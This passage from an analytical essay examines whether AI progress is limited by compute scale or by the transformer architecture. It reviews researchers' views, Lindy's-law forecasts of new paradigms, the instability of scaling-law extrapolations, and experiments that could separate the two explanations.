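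Marcus's label, "neurosymbolic," fits code execution well enough, because a program follows explicit rules. But the network determines when to use a program, writes it, and interprets the result. The software that runs the program contains almost no human knowledge about the problem. Sutton warned researchers against building such knowledge into their systems, so a coding assistant can be neurosymbolic and still follow the Bitter Lesson.

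### What insiders expect

Several prominent researchers and executives now say that new ideas matter more, or may be necessary, but their statements imply quite different things about the transformer.

Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours. He expects another student, who does very well after 100 hours, to have the better career.

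Sutskever also suggests a value function as a partial remedy. It estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. The model could then learn from a bad step without waiting for the final score. But he thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so the gain would be in efficiency. He treats poor generalisation as more fundamental. The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements, although "something important" will still be missing. Neither statement shows whether the missing thing is a different network or a different way of training the present one.

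Sam Altman spoke more directly about architecture in 2026, betting that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and contrasts the bet with Altman's claim, 14 months earlier, to know how to build AGI.

The quotation doesn't support the headline, because Altman says only that a much better architecture probably exists, not that AGI needs one. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Altman was speaking to a room of students, and the quotation reads like advice on where to look for a breakthrough. It supports the efficiency reading, since another gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation put at about 77 times for 2017 budgets, would be very valuable whether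 or not there is a limit to what transformers can do.

Altman's other statements are consistent with this. In February 2026, The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* reported that he told student programmers that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling it "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of language models. He has an interest in saying so, because his company is raising money for computing capacity.

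Marcus also lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the people losing faith, because Musk said his company xAI was "not built right" and Zuckerberg delayed a Meta model. Neither fact is clearly about scaling, since a company can be badly organised or a product delayed for many reasons.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to neutral. Transformer quotes him saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and that there is a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. He concedes that the present approach may not be enough, but his view is far from Booch's verdict because it leaves about an even chance that no such idea is needed.

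OpenAI has spent money on the possibility of a new architecture. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its research on architecture. 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父* relays press reports that he will also keep developing the existing transformer. Hiring him makes sense even if OpenAI thinks a replacement is unlikely, because the company spends billions of dollars a year on compute, and a design that saved a tenth of that would pay for many researchers.

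### How soon a new paradigm might come

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm. Many of the critics who say it needs one conclude that it must be far away.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years so far will probably last about *t* more. In one common form, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is

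*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, so the chance of going another nine without an equally important advance is 9/18, or one half. The chance of going another three without one is 9/12, which leaves a 25 percent chance of an advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. People who expect language models to reach AGI give similar timelines for it.

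The result depends heavily on what counts as a comparable advance. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes test-time compute in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, the same formula gives a 25 percent chance within eight months. If it needs something as basic as the neural network, which he dates to the 1950s, reaching a 25 percent chance would take more than 20 years. The formula also gives the chance of any major advance, which may not be the one AGI needs. Alexander replies that the field has far more researchers than before and that AI will increasingly help them, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

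He also argues, without relying on the formula, that new paradigms have tended to let scaling continue after more compute stopped improving an older method. If language models stall, he expects a few confused months while companies try the ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from about where it left off. The data centres would already exist, so a new design could quickly get as much compute as it could use.

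Companies might not recognise a better design within a few months, because it can look no better than the old one in small tests, as the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM suggests. It might also run poorly on existing chips. But if Alexander is right about how paradigms work, even someone who accepts that the transformer is the wrong architecture could expect its successor to need enormous amounts of compute.

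## Evidence that would separate a limit of scale from a limit of architecture

Defenders and critics of the transformer can both explain most of what has happened since 2022, so settling the dispute requires experiments for which they predict different results. Continuing to scale a transformer to see whether its loss curve flattens is the obvious test, but it could take a very long time to be informative, because loss can keep falling steadily well before it nears a floor.

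### Two curves that part late

Suppose the error of one family of models follows 2C^(−0.10) and the error of another follows 0.5 + 1.5C^(−0.133), where C is compute as a multiple of the starting run's. Both errors start at 2 and at first fall at almost the same rate. With enough compute, the first family's error can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the second's never falls below 0.5.

| Compute, relative to the start | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 0.5 | Difference |
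|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 47% |

A difference of 4 percent can be hard to detect because researchers don't know the formulas in advance and have to estimate them from their runs. If the true curve had a floor and they fitted a power law without one to the errors at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute, they would get an exponent of about 0.091, and the fit would be within 0.7 percent of every point. At a million times the starting compute, it would predict an error of 0.56, when the true value is 0.74.

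Even a correct estimate of the loss floor would not show whether the floor comes from the text, which would limit every architecture, or from a pattern that this network can't represent.

### How unstable extrapolated fits are

The same problem occurs with real transformers. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to separate samples of training runs, using networks with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely, and predictions far beyond the data depend mostly on the floor.

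In one of their comparisons, the winning design depended on an assumption about the floor. A transformer rescales the numbers passing through each layer, either before or after the layer's main calculation. Rescaling beforehand worked better at the sizes the team tested. In the fitted curves, rescaling afterward overtook it at larger sizes when each design could have its own floor, but not when both had to share one.

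Small errors in the slope matter too. Gundlach and colleagues give margins of at most 0.001 for the exponents in their comparison of LSTMs and transformers. Yet when they changed the gap between those exponents by a quarter and kept the rest of the formula fixed, their estimate of total progress by 2023 went from 3,360 times to as little as 17 times or as much as 2.16 million times. The range is much narrower when the curves must pass through a measured loss, but it still covers a factor of more than 70.

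These calculations assume that a curve keeps its shape. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues treat scaling curves as several power laws joined by bends, or breaks. With one break, their formula is

L = a + bC^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

- a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve.
- d is the compute at which the break occurs.
- c₀ is the exponent well before the break, and c₀ + c₁ is the exponent well after it.
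- f sets how gradual the bend is.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" reports that curves usually needed few breaks and that its formula extrapolated accurately. But runs that stop well short of a sharp break contain almost no information about it. Suppose the loss has a floor of zero, the scaling exponent halves from 0.10 to 0.05 at the break, and f, which sets how gradual the break is, equals 0.5. At a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, the loss differs from that of an unbroken curve by less than 0.03 percent.

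*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several formulas on nine sets of results by withholding the runs with the most training data and predicting them from the others. DeepMind's formula had a smaller error than the one-break formula on six sets and a larger one on three. Adding a second break made little difference. The formulas with breaks were at a disadvantage because they use only one measure of scale, while DeepMind's uses both parameters and data. Still, a more flexible curve does not make up for missing data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises reporting only a single best-fitting curve, because this hides how uncertain the extrapolation is.

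### Comparing the slopes of two designs

A better experiment is to train two designs on the same text, as researchers did with the LSTM and the transformer, and measure whether the compute saved grows with scale. The compute budgets should span several powers of ten. The saving should stay constant if the data determine the slope, but some design should show a growing saving if the efficiency reading is right.

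Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful test of this kind in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They made two main changes to an ordinary transformer. They added a "boundary operator", which rescales the numbers passing between blocks of layers and adds back the output of the earliest block. They also made the network deeper by copying its middle layers at some point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training.

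Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, the saving from the boundary operator alone rose from 1.12 to 1.25 times, and the saving from the boundary operator and growth together rose from 1.30 to 1.55 times. For a transformer that was deeper from the start and had neither change, the saving stayed at 1.08 times.

So the slopes differ, but not by much. With each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage of the version that grows increases by about 9 percent, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM multiplies by 2.4. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ operations. Unlike the savings they measured directly, this projection assumes that all the designs have the same floor.

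Tuning is the main confounder. The version with the boundary operator lost its steeper slope when Chen and colleagues trained it with the ordinary transformer's settings. A researcher who tested a rival design that way could reject a good idea. The problem is worst in small networks, where researchers test most rivals. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings, and 7.9 percent came close to the best result in networks with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With 4 combinations per size they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

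Researchers also need to explain a steeper or lower curve before crediting it to a design principle. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, does better than a transformer for the same compute. The xLSTM models do better because recurrent updates take less arithmetic than attention, so the same compute can train a larger network. They don't seem to learn more per parameter, since the best models of both kinds lie close to a single line relating loss to size. The result also suggests that a recurrent model need not have the old LSTM's flat curve.

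### Changing the text and keeping the network

The reverse experiment is to train the same network on different bodies of text. The curve should change shape with the text if the text determines the slope or the plateau, and keep its shape if the network determines them.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, newer text saved more compute than newer recipes, and the two improvements were mostly independent. Adding a recipe's usual effect to a text's usual effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the newer text helped older networks too. But the experimenters leave open whether either saving grows with scale, which a test of slopes has to establish.

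Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of the designs on web text already filtered for educational value. Benchmark performance improved by a constant factor, and the difference in slope between the designs stayed about the same. Such filtering therefore seems to reduce the training needed to reach a given score without making performance improve faster with scale.

Researchers can't use loss as the common measure here because some text is easier to predict than other text. They have to use benchmarks, which favour training text that resembles the questions. In the podcast's experiment, models trained on a collection that included patents, legal opinions and medical papers scored worse than models trained on an older set of ordinary web pages. The experimenters suspect that multiple-choice questions in everyday English tested little of what the models had learned from the collection.

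### Trying to move a plateau

When a loss curve flattens, researchers can change the network and see whether the plateau moves. If it does, the old network was at least part of the cause. If many different networks stop at the same loss, the cause is more likely the training text.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives an exact test for network size. It compares the loss of a well-trained large model with the loss a smaller one would reach on unlimited text. If the smaller model's loss would be lower, it was only undertrained. If its loss would still be higher, more text can't close the gap. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a network with about 3 billion parameters would need unlimited text to match Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and a smaller network could never match it.

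Chen and colleagues shifted a performance plateau by changing how the network used its parameters. When they trained networks on 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, the biggest ones memorised the text and did worse on new material. They then tried looped transformers, which reuse their layers, as the recursive BabyLM models do. More loops delayed this decline and reduced the lowest loss. At the largest budget, about seven loops worked best and lowered the loss by 0.11.

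However, training settings can also move a plateau. Increasing weight decay lowered the loss of the bigger networks. Looping still matched their best loss with 2.2 times less compute, so the design did matter. In reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri's team, a plateau moved when they calculated one layer more precisely. Researchers need to rule out settings and rounding errors like these before they attribute a plateau to the network.

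### Changing the design on a task that stays hard

None of the experiments so far tests the ceiling reading directly. A direct test requires a task that researchers have reason to think transformers of every size will fail.

Tracking shuffled cups without writing anything down would be a good test. Researchers could train transformers of equal depth and increasing width, and record the longest series of swaps each can track. They could then replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, keeping the training examples, depth and compute the same. If the architecture sets the limit on this task, widening the transformers should help little, while even a small recurrent network should track far longer series. If the wider transformers keep catching up with the recurrent networks, the limit is one of scale.

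Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps complicates the result because the steps can help it get around its limit, but a model that can't write them is unlike the systems people use. It makes sense to run the test with and without written steps and measure the compute used. If the transformer succeeds with written steps but needs a hundred times the compute, the result supports the view that the architecture is inefficient rather than incapable of the task.

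Specialized training is another confounder. Chen and colleagues cite small "recursive reasoning" models that matched the leading models of their time on some reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters. But researchers trained the small models specifically for those tasks, whereas a language model has to handle a wide range of tasks. A newer recursive model, HRM-Text, has 1 billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train, and competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. It learned from questions paired with answers instead of ordinary text, so it is hard to tell how much its design contributed.

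A new design can also do better on one task and worse on another. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, looped networks reasoned about as well as ordinary transformers that did the same number of layer calculations, but were much worse at recalling facts. A test of this kind therefore needs to include ordinary tasks as well as the hard one.

### Matching a child's supply of text

Researchers could compare designs with a human learner by limiting training to 100 million words, forbidding help from models trained on more, and using tests on which children's scores are known. If the brain's advantage comes from its architecture, some new design should eventually score much closer to a child than a transformer does. If it comes from inherited structure, the senses and the ability to act, every design that learns only from text should fall short of children's scores.

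The BabyLM entries have not come close overall, although some do well on grammar. In the looping experiment, which used a similar amount of text, design still mattered when text was scarce, but the 2.2-fold saving was in compute rather than in the amount of text.

Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have recently become much better at learning from each example. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data instead. If he is right, critics can say that the transformer's weakness has been hard to fix. Defenders can answer that developers had little reason to work on it while text was plentiful. That answer should weaken as text becomes scarcer, because developers now have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem.

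A success would show that the transformer wastes data, but not that it has a ceiling.

### Forecasting before a large run

Forecasts make a result harder to explain away. Before a developer starts a large training run, each side would give an independent body its predicted scores on specific tests, with a margin of error. The tests would have to stay secret until the run had finished, so nobody could train on them.

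The choice of what to predict matters most. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim, that error falls as a power law with more compute, can be refuted, but the strong claim, that new abilities appear as error falls, can't be, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. Critics who say that something important will always be missing have the same problem.

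Forecasts of the weak claim have been accurate. Besides OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, Chen and colleagues predicted the results of a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of any run in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast, and its benchmark score was 0.387 against a predicted 0.384. But if the loss was between 2 and 3, as is usual for a model of this size, the miss was 1 to 1.5 percent, about as large as the difference between the two invented curves after a tenfold increase.

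Marcus and Altman could both expect the next model's loss to fall on the scaling curve, so a correct forecast of loss wouldn't favour either. Testing an ability they disagree about might. Suppose a defender of scaling gives an 80 percent chance that the next model will work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within 100 moves, and a critic gives 20 percent. Success would shift the odds fourfold towards the defender's view, and failure would shift them as far towards the critic's. Three such forecasts on unrelated abilities would shift the odds 64-fold if the model passed all three or failed all three.

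### Why the decisive versions are missing

Researchers seldom train rival designs at large scale. The Allen Institute's hybrid used about 1/80 of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and the largest run by Chen and colleagues used about 1/16,000. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight GPUs in three days.

Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, if the training text grows in proportion to the model. A university can therefore tune a small rival to the transformer properly, but it can't pay for the large run that would show whether the rival's advantage lasts. Thousands of researchers, meanwhile, have tuned the transformer over nine years.

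The transformer also has chips that suit it. Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, calls this kind of advantage the hardware lottery. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*, her 2021 paper of that name argues that progress often depends on which ideas run best on the available hardware, not on which are scientifically best. Suppose a rival needs a fifth of the transformer's operations but uses only 4 percent of a chip's top speed, while the transformer uses 40 percent. The rival will take twice as long to train, and a developer paying by the hour will choose the transformer. Researchers should therefore report both operations and hours. The variants that Chen and colleagues tested became more efficient with scale on both measures, but they are close relatives of the transformer and use the same chips well.

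Secrecy is the last obstacle. Chen and colleagues mention another team whose looped mixture-of-experts network showed savings that grew with scale, but its data and architecture were private, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Narayanan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that training on YouTube videos, not only their transcripts, might unlock new abilities, but noted that outsiders could not know whether Google had already tried it. If leading developers have tested a successor to the transformer and given up, they may never publish the result.

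### Hooker's case against scaling

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. She argues in a more recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Her main evidence is that small models now outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

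She credits methods that add little training compute, such as learning from instructions, step-by-step reasoning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. She objects that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss. Her new company, Adaption Labs, aims to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining. Fortune (2026) describes this as a significant bet against the industry's prevailing wisdom. She therefore has a commercial interest in her argument, as Altman has in the opposite one.

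Her objection about loss is sound, and studies of individual tasks support it. The comparisons between models are weaker evidence. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on about 15 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Llama-3 also came out later and had better training text and methods. The comparison shows that a new small model can beat an old large one, but not that extra size has stopped helping. Within the Llama 3 family, where the methods were similar, scores rose with compute.

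Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a more rigorous argument for Hooker's side in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They expect diminishing returns to bring the abilities of small and large developers closer together. By DeepMind's formula, a tenfold lead in compute lowers the avoidable loss by 30 percent. That is a reduction of 0.07 when the avoidable loss is 0.24, but less than 0.02 when it is 0.06.

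The best reply to Hooker comes from the later LSTM study by Gundlach's team, although they did not write it as a reply. Hooker contrasts better methods with more compute, but the study suggests that the most important methods help mainly at large scale. By its reconstruction, all the improvements since the LSTM give only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at a 2023 compute budget. Distillation also fits this reply, because it depends on a large model. The reply's weakness is that it relies on a long extrapolation, and such extrapolations have proved very unstable.

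Neither Hooker's evidence nor the reply counts against the transformer, because all four models in her two comparisons are transformers.

| Test | Evidence now available | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the slopes of two designs | Transformers scale much better than LSTMs. The changes that Chen and colleagues tested give slightly steeper curves. | Moderate, because the runs were small and tuning matters a great deal |
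| Keep the network and change the text | Newer text saved more compute than newer recipes. Text statistics predicted the slopes of small transformers. | Moderate at small scale, unknown at the frontier |
| Try to move a plateau | Looping, weight decay and more precise arithmetic have all moved one. | Good evidence that plateaus mislead, but little about the largest models |
| Change the design on a task that stays hard | Theorems limit what a transformer can do in one pass. Controlled changes of design are rare. | Strong for a single pass, if a standard conjecture holds, but weak once the model can write steps |
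| Match a child's supply of text | Some models learn grammar well from 100 million words. No design matches a child overall. | Weak, because children also have senses and inherited brain structure |
| Forecast before a large run | Forecasts of loss have been accurate. Few forecasts name an ability and a score. | Strong for loss, very weak for general intelligence |
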